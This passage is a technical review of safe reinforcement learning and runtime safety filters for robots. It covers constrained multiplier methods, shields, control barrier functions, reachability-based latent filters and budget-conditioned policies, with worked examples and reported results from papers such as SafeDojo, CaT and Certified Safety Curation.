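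A robot must collide with obstacles before it can learn from its own collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this learning into a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after a series of actions. The VLA proposes eight actions at a time, and the world model generates the resulting video. One classifier then scores progress on the task, while another predicts the probability that each action will cause contact with an obstacle. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and a multiplier keeps this cost near or below a budget of 0.2.

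The world model and the cost classifier learned from simulated runs, half of which had collisions, with 1,500 runs for each group of four tasks. On a benchmark with obstacles near the target object, the robot completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in new positions along the robot's path, the rates were almost equal, at 49.62% for the robot and 49.50% for SafeVLA. In a small number of trials on five tasks, a real Franka robot given further training on collision-free demonstrations completed the task 76% of the time, and 70% of the time without a collision.

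Filtering unsafe actions afterwards did worse in the same comparison. In the tests with obstacles near the target, a VLA with the safety layer AEGIS finished safely in 28.5% of episodes, compared with 39.0% without it, largely because it completed fewer tasks. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, argues that training methods such as SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective and enforce nothing once the robot is running.

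The contact classifier in *SafeDojo* had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97, far above the scores of ShieldVLA's judge. The two tests used different images, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a small network trained for one task may well be more reliable than a general model. However, it can enforce only the limit it was trained on. SafeDojo's classifier learned only from collisions, so a cup that passes 1 cm above the laptop does not count as a violation.

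### When the model's interpretation is not the user's

The main objection to using models this way is that the robot follows the model's interpretation of the limit, which may differ from the user's. If the model treats "away from my laptop" as 10 cm and the user meant the other end of the table, the robot can break the user's limit every day while its measured cost stays at zero. Better training won't reveal the problem, because the training cost contains the same mistake.

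Feng and colleagues partly address this by keeping the interpretation readable. A user or engineer can see a 0.1 m buffer in the template and change it, which is impossible when the limit exists only inside a neural network. Their system can also ask about an ambiguous request, but this does not help when the language model is confident in a wrong interpretation.

Tayal and Nambi concede that their method learns the safe region implied by the rubric, which may differ from the true one. They could measure the difference only on the simple car task, where the true distance to each obstacle was available. Training on that distance gave a success rate of 38% and a cost of 1.13, compared with 32% and 1.30 for training on the rubric. They also argue that dividing the rubric into separate questions makes errors easier to fix, since an engineer can find the question responsible and rewrite it without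 changing the others.

Accepting limits in words also raises the question of who may set or change them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that VLAs inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including sensitivity to instructions planted by an attacker. It is dangerous for a robot to loosen a limit at anyone's request, though tightening one may be merely inconvenient.

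A few safety labels could expose a wrong interpretation before the robot starts work. The system could show the user simulated clips of the cup passing the laptop at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 m and ask which are acceptable. If the user rejects the clip at 0.3 m, a buffer of 0.1 m is too small, even if it looked reasonable in the template.

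## Keeping within limits during training

Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to satisfy the constraint only by the end of training, and many of the policies they produce along the way may break it. A few are designed to keep every policy within the limit throughout training.

The difference often doesn't matter in a simulator, where a breach hurts nobody. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) set safe exploration aside for this reason in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. It matters a great deal when a robot keeps learning in a user's home. It can also matter in simulation, because if the cost is still moving above and below the budget when an engineer stops training, the final policy may exceed it.

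### Adjusting the multiplier after every batch

The most common algorithms train on the reward minus λ times the cost, as a penalty does, but keep changing λ. This avoids the search for a fixed weight, which may not exist. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate the mean cost.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(mean cost − d)), where η is a step size.
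3. Improve the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on r − λc.

Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.5, the step size is 0.05, the mean cost is 30 and the budget is 25. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, so each unit of cost now cancels 0.75 units of reward. SafeVLA used this kind of multiplier to train its household robot.

The weakness is that λ depends on the whole history of excess costs, so it responds late. To see the effect, suppose that the cost holds steady when λ = 1, and that each round of training lowers the mean cost by 4 for every unit that λ is above 1 and raises it by 4 for every unit below. Starting from the numbers above, training proceeds as follows:

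| Round | λ | Mean cost after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 25.6 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 30.1 |

The multiplier λ peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, so the cost keeps falling and the policy becomes overcautious. Then λ drops too far and the cost climbs again. After 14 rounds, training is back where it started. The average cost over the cycle equals the budget of 25, but half of the 14 policies exceed it.

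### Damping the swings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the ordinary update as integral control, which corrects a system according to its accumulated error. Engineers have long known that integral control alone tends to overshoot. The usual remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms. Writing g for the mean cost minus the budget, the multiplier becomes

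λ = max(0, K_P · g + K_I · (sum of all past g) + K_D · (change in g))

The first term responds immediately to the current excess, and the last responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget. In the example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.1 raises λ to 1.25 in the first round instead of 0.75. The cost then falls only to 24.2 before rising again, and it stays within 0.2 of the budget from round 11 onward.

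Someone has to choose the PID controller's three gains, and values that work for one task may fail on another. Sootla and colleagues found that PID control made training more stable but produced final policies about as safe as those trained without it.

The 2026 method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two further changes. The first is a moving target. Instead of demanding the budget immediately, the algorithm sets a reference cost that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget. If the cost starts at 30 and is not changing, the reference after t rounds is

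25 + 5(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed. With k = 0.1, the reference is 28.7 after 10 rounds and 25.2 after 50. The second change is a running estimate of everything that moves the cost other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's own learning. The algorithm corrects λ for this "disturbance" before its effects build up. PID control is a special case of the resulting formula.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduces the rate of violations during training by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. These figures match the best of several settings on one simulated car task, compared with PID control. In the main comparison on that task, which averages over several training runs, the violation rate was 47%, compared with 72% for PID control, and the average cost was 30, compared with 49. With a different underlying algorithm,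 the violation rates were nearly the same, at 71% and 73%.

The method reduces the swings but does not keep training within the limit, and the moving target is designed to allow early violations. On a simulated swimming robot, the finished policies had violation rates of 12% and 14% with two underlying algorithms, compared with 38% and 28% under PID control. These tests used no real robots.

### A separate multiplier for every state

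A single λ penalizes a breach equally in every state. A λ high enough to slow the arm beside a seated person may also slow it needlessly on the far side of the room. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* had already tried this in 2021, but its training oscillated. Using a network makes oscillation worse because when λ overshoots in one state, the network generalises the error to similar states, including safe ones. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, the network can also lose the high multiplier it had learned for that region.

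The new method counters this with a quadratic penalty and a different way of training the network. Let F(s) be the discounted number of breaches expected after state s. The policy's objective now includes λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)², so the effective price of a breach is

λ(s) + ρF(s)

With λ(s) = 0.5, ρ = 5 and F(s) = 0.1, the penalty weight is already 1.0 before λ(s) changes. The extra term works like the proportional term in PID control.

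Ordinary gradient steps on a network's parameters also don't change its output by the intended amount. The algorithm instead calculates the multiplier's target value, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), and trains the network to output it. In the experiments, it did this only once every 200 policy updates to give the policy time to adapt.

On eight simulated tasks, this method gave the best overall combination of return and cost among eight algorithms. Replacing the calculated targets with ordinary gradient steps made the oscillations larger again. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. When the simulated robot moved faster, λ(s) rose around each obstacle, because the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, because the robot leaves it sooner. An engineer could use a map of λ(s) to check where a policy gives the limit the most weight.

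Although the method is meant to enforce the limit in every state, the experiments allowed F(s) to be as high as 0.1 because a strict limit made the policies too cautious. The convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy and that the expected number of breaches is a convex function of it. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for a robot controlled by a neural network.

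### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues avoid multipliers. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget z to the robot's state and changes the reward. The robot receives the ordinary task reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty at every remaining step once z falls below zero. An engineer can make both changes in a layer of software around the simulator, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

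If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite score would stay within budget in every episode. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. On a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. At 10,000 and above, the number rose again, probably because such large penalties cause numerical problems when task rewards lie between 0 and 1.

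The same task shows why it helps to include z in the state. Algorithms that limited only the average cost learned to incur high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others, so the average stayed within the limit while individual episodes went far over it. A Sauté policy without z in its state could not tell how much more cost it could incur, so it stayed well below the limit and did the task worse.

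Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within budget in all test episodes of a simpler pendulum task, but a few episodes of a harder navigation task exceeded it. Each additional limit would add another number to the state, and Sootla and colleagues did not test several limits at once. They acknowledge that the method does not prevent breaches during training, since the robot learns the consequences of exceeding the budget by exceeding it.

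### Cutting off future reward

Engineers often end a simulated episode when a robot falls over, so that it loses whatever reward it could still have earned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, extend this idea to limits in general. In their method, constraints as terminations, a breach triggers a probability δ of losing all future reward:

δ = p · min(1, excess / largest recent excess)

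The simulated robot keeps moving, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. If the robot breaks several limits, the algorithm uses the largest δ.

Suppose p = 0.25, the largest recent excess is 0.10 m/s, and the arm moves at 0.30 m/s, which is 0.05 m/s over the limit. Then δ = 0.125, and the arm keeps 87.5% of its future reward. Four such steps in a row would leave 59%. Because δ grows with the excess, the robot can learn that 0.26 m/s is better than 0.30 m/s even though both are too fast.

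The penalty for a breach is therefore a share of the reward still to come, so there is no penalty when no reward remains. In the cup example, where the only reward is for the handover, nothing would stop the arm from speeding as it withdraws afterwards. A designer would have to add a reward for the rest of the episode. Rewards also can't be negative, or the robot might break a limit to escape them.

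Chane-Sane and colleagues used p = 1 for limits that should never be broken, such as the ban on the robot's body hitting the ground. For most other limits, including those on torque, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could break them early and learn to recover. When p was 1 for every limit, the robot broke a limit at almost every step at the start, received no useful feedback and never learned to walk.

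The researchers trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, in simulation with more than 60 limits and then tested it on real obstacles. Its joint torque should not exceed 3 Nm. The "task as reward" policies earned a reward for following speed commands, while the "task as constraint" policies treated straying from those commands as breaking another limit. The table averages the results of four trained policies of each kind, each of which attempted every obstacle ten times.

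| Obstacle | Task as reward: crossed | Time over torque limit | Task as constraint: crossed | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

These are low rates for hardware, and the platform was about as high as the robot's body. But the first kind of policy often stayed off the sideways stairs, which makes it easy to keep torque low. The robot also did not have to sense the obstacles itself, because cameras around the room tracked its position and software used this to supply the shape of the terrain.

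### Restricting each update in advance

All of these methods correct a policy after it has overspent. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Kim and colleagues set out the problem that such methods solve at each update:

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_old) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_old) ≤ Δ

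The advantage A(s, a) measures how much more return an action brings than the old policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. If the old policy has a cost of 24, the budget is 25 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.01, since 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is the difference between the budget and the old policy's cost.

The prediction relies on states that the old policy visited, so it is accurate only for policies similar to the old one. The last condition therefore limits D, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The set of policies within this limit is called a trust region.

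In principle, this keeps every policy within the budget or close to it, but the algorithm has to simplify the problem further to solve it and estimate the advantages from limited data. Mestres and colleagues note that methods of this type generally do not guarantee that the constraint is met throughout learning. CPO also needs second derivatives, which make it slow and awkward to program.

### Fewer rewards to tune on legged robots

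Kim and colleagues kept the trust region but replaced the cost condition with a logarithmic barrier. For each limit, they add

log(d − J_C(π))/t

to the objective, where t is a constant. The barrier has almost no effect while the cost is far below the budget and pushes back ever harder as the cost approaches it. With t = 100, the push is 0.001 when 10 units of budget remain and 0.1 when only 0.1 remains. Unlike a multiplier, the barrier has no memory, so it cannot lag behind.

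The logarithm is undefined for a policy that exceeds its budget, and an untrained robot exceeds almost every budget. The algorithm therefore starts with a looser budget and tightens it as the policy improves. If the policy's cost is 40 and the target is 25, the temporary budget might be 40.5. The algorithm is thus one of the methods that satisfy the limits only at the end of training.

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to save engineers' time. Designers of walking robots usually write many reward terms, for things like foot slip and joint speed, and adjust the weights by trial and error, which the researchers say often takes months. Five earlier controllers they list used between 6 and 14 terms. Their own controller used three, for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, and handled the other requirements with eleven constraints.

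They trained seven simulated robots, from an 11 kg quadruped to the 135 kg humanoid Atlas, and changed only the reward weight for torque between them. They also adjusted some constraints by hand, such as how high the feet should lift, but these have physical units, so an engineer who wants a foot to clear 10 cm can enter that value directly. Changing only the constraints also made a trotting robot bound, or crawl under an obstacle.

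Doubling the reward weight for torque or smoothness changed the robot's behaviour, but the robot still satisfied all eleven constraints. A user's limits should hold after that kind of retuning, and there is no reason to expect they would with fixed penalties.

The laboratory had two of the seven robots, and both walked over rough ground outdoors. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from one of them, Raibo, 0.7% of joint readings were outside the permitted angles, 0.1% were over the speed limit and 0.2% were over the torque limit. The budget for each was 2.5%. This check mattered because the policy on the real robot had only learned to imitate the constrained policy, which relied on information available only in the simulator.

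The torque figures for Raibo and Solo-12 are not directly comparable because Kim and colleagues averaged over all 12 joints, while Chane-Sane and colleagues counted any moment when at least one joint was over the limit. If no two of Raibo's joints were ever over the limit at once, breaches in 0.2% of readings would mean that some joint was over the limit 2.4% of the time.

### Robust safe gradient flow

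Mestres and colleagues go further than CPO and prove a bound on the violation throughout training. Their method is called robust safe gradient flow. Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus the budget, so that it is negative when the policy is within the limit, and let g be the change in the policy's parameters θ that would most improve the task. The algorithm finds the change ξ that is closest to g among those satisfying

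αV(θ) + ∇V(θ) · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and then updates θ ← θ + hξ, where α, β and the step size h are positive constants.

The middle term predicts how the cost will change, and the last term leaves a margin for the error in that prediction, which grows with the size of the step. The first term determines how much the cost may rise. Suppose the policy has one parameter, each unit of which adds 4 to the cost, with α = 0.1 and β = 1. If the policy is 2 units under budget, the condition becomes

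−0.2 + 4ξ + 0.5ξ² ≤ 0

so ξ can be at most about 0.05. If the best change for the task were 0.3, the algorithm would cut it to 0.05. If the policy were 2 units over budget, ξ would have to be −0.05 or lower, so the update would have to reduce the cost whatever happened to the reward.

If the estimates are exact and the steps are small enough, each update uses at most a fraction αh of the remaining budget (5% in this example, where h = 0.5), so the policy can approach the limit but never cross it.

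A real algorithm has to estimate V and its gradient from episodes, and Mestres and colleagues account for the errors. After t updates with a constant step size,

V(θₜ) ≤ (1 − αh)ᵗ V(θ₀) + [1 − (1 − αh)ᵗ] c̄

c̄ = ζ + ε + (√n · ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here ζ is the systematic error in the estimated cost, ζ′ is the systematic error in each component of its gradient, ε is the sampling error, n is the number of parameters, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. If training starts within the limit, no later policy exceeds it by more than c̄. If training starts outside it, the initial excess shrinks towards c̄. With αh = 0.05, an initial excess of 20 would contribute less than 1 after 60 updates. An engineer who wants strict compliance can lower the budget by c̄.

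The bound holds with probability at least 1 − Kp over K updates, where p is the chance that the estimates fail at any given update. It applies to each policy's expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. It also assumes that at least one permitted change exists at every update.

### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues combined the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. PPO proposes a change, and the algorithm keeps it if it satisfies the condition or substitutes the nearest permitted change if it doesn't. They trained the policies in simulation and transferred them to real robots without further training.

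The Unitree G1 humanoid had to respect a different limit in each task:

- **Walking:** keep the body at least 0.67 m high and close to upright, with its weight over its feet.
- **Squatting:** keep the body at least 0.4 m high.
- **Crawling:** keep the body and head no more than 0.2 m high.

In all three tasks, the robot breached a limit in far fewer episodes with this method than with PPO alone. In the walking task, the method eventually earned a similar reward to PPO. In the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with an adjustable multiplier and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well once the researchers had found a suitable penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task.

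The Crazyflie, a small drone, had to stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles, some of which flew towards it, while flying to a target that moved every five seconds. Here the violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties broke the limit more often, and its training became unstable when the researchers raised the penalties. The real drone dodged two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The hardware tests are demonstrations, so the measured violation rates come from simulation.

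Mestres and colleagues admit that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including those on the step size and the number of episodes. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient samples between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, the theorem would require about 456 million episodes per update, while the experiments ran between 2,048 and 8,192 simulated robots in parallel. PPO also introduces systematic errors that nobody has bounded tightly. Finally, the crawling limit changed from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, which the proof does not cover.

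They also describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. With their humanoid settings of α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, the bound guarantees only that an initial excess shrinks by about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. Because α is so small, c̄ also includes the squared gradient error multiplied by at least 25,000. The evidence that the humanoid keeps within its limits comes from the experiments, so an engineer using the method on a new robot would have to measure the violations again.

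## Keeping within limits during operation

A policy that stayed within its budget in training can still break a limit in a user's home, where a person may lean forward or the camera may miss them. A safety filter can correct the robot's actions just before the motors execute them. Because the filter leaves the policy unchanged, it can work with a policy trained by any method, or even with a person steering the robot by remote control.

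### Shields

A logic shield enforces rules about events and places, such as "do not go behind my chair". An engineer translates the rule into an automaton, as with the temporal logic rules described earlier, and combines it with a simplified model of what each action can lead to. Software then works out in advance which actions leave the robot able to keep following the rule, and the shield blocks all others. The shield must look ahead because a robot that needs two steps to stop will break the rule if the shield blocks only the final step.

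The shield's model of the physics can be approximate, but it must include everything the robot's actions can cause, and the shield's sensors must detect which state the robot is in.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* adapts shielding to budgets. At each step, the shield allows an action only if its predicted cost is at most

(remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

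With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the robot uses only 2 in the first 50 steps, the threshold rises to 8/50 = 0.16. The method also lowers the threshold in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% without changing the policy.

The rule suits costs that vary by degree. With the cup example's 0-or-1 cost and a budget of 2, it would block every breach until the last steps of the episode, so the user's allowance would go almost unused. The guarantee also requires accurate cost predictions and a permitted fallback action in every state. An arm that is already too close and moving too fast may have no such action.

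### A barrier that slows the arm

A control barrier function is a number h that is positive inside the limit, zero at its edge and negative beyond it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a rate chosen by the engineer. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose the user wants the robot's hand to stay at least 0.5 m away and will reach out to take the cup. Then h is the gap minus 0.5 m. With α = 1 per second and the person sitting still, the hand may approach at up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 m/s when it is 0.9 m away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. If it starts at 0.9 m and always moves at the highest speed this condition permits, the gap is 0.65 m after one second and 0.55 m after two, and it never reaches 0.5 m. The speed limit of 0.25 m/s within 1 m would be a second condition, and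 the filter would apply whichever was stricter.

If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s at a gap of 0.9 m, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed, 0.4 m/s. For an arm with many joints, finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can usually solve in real time.

The calculation requires three kinds of knowledge:

- **The gap.** If the camera overestimates it by 0.1 m, the hand can come within 0.4 m of the person.
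- **The person's movement.** If they lean forward at 0.2 m/s, the hand may approach at only 0.2 m/s from 0.9 m away. At 0.6 m, it has to retreat at 0.1 m/s.
- **The robot's brakes.** Following the permitted speed from 0.9 m requires the arm to slow down at 0.4 m/s². With α = 10, the filter would permit 4 m/s at that distance, and the arm would have to brake at 40 m/s², which it may be unable to do.

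In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) notes that barrier functions are efficient to use but hard to design for complex robots. An engineer has to find a function h for which a permitted action always exists, and the distance to the nearest obstacle often does not meet this requirement because it ignores speed.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

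Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates such a function from a model of the robot instead of relying on an engineer to guess it. The engineer supplies a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in states that count as failures, and a model f(s, a) of the next state. The safety value V then satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

This makes V(s) the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Where V is negative, the robot cannot avoid failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls this region the backward reachable set.

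Suppose the arm is 0.6 m from the person, approaching at 0.5 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 0.125 m to stop, so it will come within 0.475 m of the person even if it brakes immediately. The margin is still +0.1 m, but the safety value is already −0.025 m. At 0.4 m/s, the arm could stop in 0.08 m, and the value would be +0.02 m.

A common reachability filter doesn't change the policy's actions until V is about to reach zero, then switches to the safest action. At 0.6 m, it would allow an approach at almost 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.1 m/s under the barrier function. The robot loses less time, but the person sees an arm come at them quickly and brake hard at the last moment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a learned safety value as a barrier function to make corrections smoother.

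Reachability also requires the most knowledge. The model must cover every relevant movement of the robot and its surroundings, and the full method assumes worst-case disturbances within stated bounds, such as the fastest the person might lean forward. Solving the equation exactly on a grid soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, with 50 values each, give about 6 × 10²³ grid cells, even without including the person.

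### Filters that work from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as a margin. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the example of spilling sweets from an open bag. No simple formula describes how a soft bag, its contents and a gripper interact, so they learn each part of the reachability calculation from data:

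1. Record the robot's camera images and actions, including failures, and train a world model on them. The model summarises each image as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. Label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output replaces the margin ℓ.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate V and learn a safety policy, without further failures on the real robot.
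4. During operation, predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is too low, execute the safety policy's action instead.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recording, the learned value indicated at step 14 that a fall was inevitable, and the blocks had visibly fallen by step 28. The table compares the filter with a policy trained only with a penalty, and with a second filter that estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

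| Over 50 runs | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The team then trained a filter for a real Franka arm on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the arm picking up a bag of sweets and spilling some. They tested it on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, which usually spills the contents. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though 26.4% of runs still had one. These figures are consistent with spills in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be between 8% and 55%.

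In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the bag's contents fell out, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%. The filter didn't hinder a better policy that rarely spilled anything. It also worked when a person controlled the arm, stopping them from jerking the bag upwards but only slowing their side-to-side movements.

Li applied the same idea to a Unitree G1 humanoid walking past one or two bins. The filter adjusts the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, while an existing walking controller moves its joints. In simulation, the robot collided in 49% of runs without a filter. A filter using only the camera reduced this to 30%, one using only lidar (laser distance sensing) to 20%, and one using both to 18%. These figures are approximate, since the unfiltered robot's success and collision rates add to 104%, though a successful run is defined as one without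 collisions.

Li also ran the filters on a real G1, after training them further on recordings from the robot. The obstacle was again a blue bin, so the thesis is stronger evidence that such a filter can run on a humanoid than that it would protect people or furniture.

### What remains of the guarantee

With an exact model, a positive safety value proves that some sequence of actions will keep the robot out of failure. In a learned filter, however, the latent state may omit something important, the world model may predict the wrong outcome, the classifier may miss a failure, and the estimate of V may be inaccurate. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their equation also averages over the outcomes possible under the world model, while classical reachability assumes the worst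 one.

A learned filter can come close to the exact solution when its training data cover the problem. In a simple simulated driving task with a known solution, one such filter received only images and the car's heading. Out of 250 starting positions where safety was possible, it kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for a filter given the car's true position and the obstacle's location.

When the researchers removed right turns from the data, the filter treated a state as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. That error makes the robot too cautious, but gaps in the data can also lead the filter to approve dangerous actions. If the recordings never show a person suddenly reaching for the cup, the world model has no basis for predicting it, and the filter may approve an action that leaves the robot no time to stop.

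Engineers therefore set the switching threshold above zero to leave a margin for error. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real arm, and more than a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill. The evidence for a learned filter's safety is its measured failure rate under the conditions tested, so a new room or object may require new tests.

### Changing a limit after training

A distance-based barrier function is easy to change. If the user increases the required gap from 0.5 to 0.6 m, the filter can use the new number at the next step. An arm already at 0.55 m would then back away at 0.05 m/s or more. A reachability filter generally needs a new safety value, because changing the failure set changes which states make failure unavoidable.

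*AnySafe* (2025) avoids that recalculation by training one filter on many possible limits. During training, it uses images from the recordings as examples of what to avoid. The user can later supply their own example, such as an image of a cup above a laptop, and the filter adapts without retraining. The filter would probably be less reliable for an image unlike anything in the recordings.

Without a filter, changing a limit may mean retraining the policy. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes for a simulated robot that must reach a goal without entering a circular forbidden area. Its baseline was PPO with an adjustable multiplier, trained to enter the area in at most 10% of episodes. Each new specification took 750,000 training steps, or about 40 minutes. The resulting policy almost always reached the goal but entered the area in 24% of episodes, so retraining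 did not enforce the limit.

TRAM itself starts from a library of 39 policies trained for other goals. After the user specifies the forbidden area, the system estimates how often each policy would enter it. At every step, it scores the available actions as

value for the new goal − c × risk of the policy

and takes the action with the highest score. The policies do not change, and the weight c controls how cautious the robot is.

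| | Reached the goal | Entered the forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, retrained for the new limit | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, low c | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, medium c | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, high c | 10.2% | 8.6% |

The robot entered the area less often than it did with the retrained policy only at the highest setting, where it rarely did its job. As with any fixed penalty, the user cannot ask for 10% directly and has to find a suitable c by trial and error. Estimating the risks from 100 runs of each of the 39 policies would also take about an hour at the reported 0.94 seconds per run if the runs were done one after another, although a computer could do many in parallel.

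### Policies that take the budget as an input

Another approach is to train one policy for a range of budgets and let the user choose a budget later. The methods described earlier that add the remaining budget to the robot's state can do this when the robot learns by trial and error. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does it with recorded data alone, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

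For each step of a recorded run, the training software calculates the cost the robot incurred from that step to the end. The network learns to predict the recorded action from this remaining cost, the run's total cost and the recent history. Suppose a recorded handover exceeded the speed limit twice, and each breach had a cost of 1. The steps before the first breach become examples of how to act with a budget of 2, and those after the second become examples for a budget of 0. In operation, the user enters a budget, and the software subtracts each cost from it as it occurs.

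SaFormer checks actions before the robot takes them. It generates several candidate actions, and a second network predicts the future cost of each. The robot discards those predicted to exceed the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest expected return from the rest.

In simulated tests with limits on total torque, SaFormer adapted to budgets within the range of costs in its data. Budgets below that range could require further training with new runs. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data include runs with many different costs. If every run had the same cost, the network could not learn what a change in the budget means.

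### Why lowering the budget may change nothing

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested whether such a setting controls a robot's behaviour. They trained a related method, the constrained decision transformer, on public recordings of 15 simulated tasks and measured the true cost of the resulting behaviour at several target costs.

| Task | Budget | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target 15 | Target equal to the budget |
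|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming below a speed limit | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | not tested | 21.5 |
| Circling within a boundary (PointCircle2) | 25 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 32.2 |
| Driving to a goal past hazards (CarGoal1) | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Pressing the right button (PointButton1) | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 104.4 | 101.2 |

The setting works on the first two tasks, although a user would have to choose a target somewhat below the real budget. On CarGoal1, it has almost no effect, and the cost is slightly higher at the strictest target than at the loosest. The transformer exceeded the budget at every target on all eight tasks that involved driving to a goal or pressing a button.

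Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that the data lack the combination of return and cost that the transformer is meant to reproduce. In the cup example, suppose the recordings contain only fast handovers, with a return of 0.67 and a cost of 20, and slow ones, with a return of 0.55 and a cost of 0. The transformer takes a target for both return and cost. If the targets are a return of 0.67 and a cost of 0, no recording matches both, and the training data contain no examples of which target should take priority. The transformer may then reproduce the fast handover. Lowering the cost target cannot help, because no recording shows a fast handover without breaches.

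The results on CarGoal1 fit this explanation. A policy that imitated all the recordings, without any targets, had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 22.4, which is within the budget. The transformer had learned to imitate the more rewarding and more dangerous runs, so its return was about 25 but its cost was close to 40.

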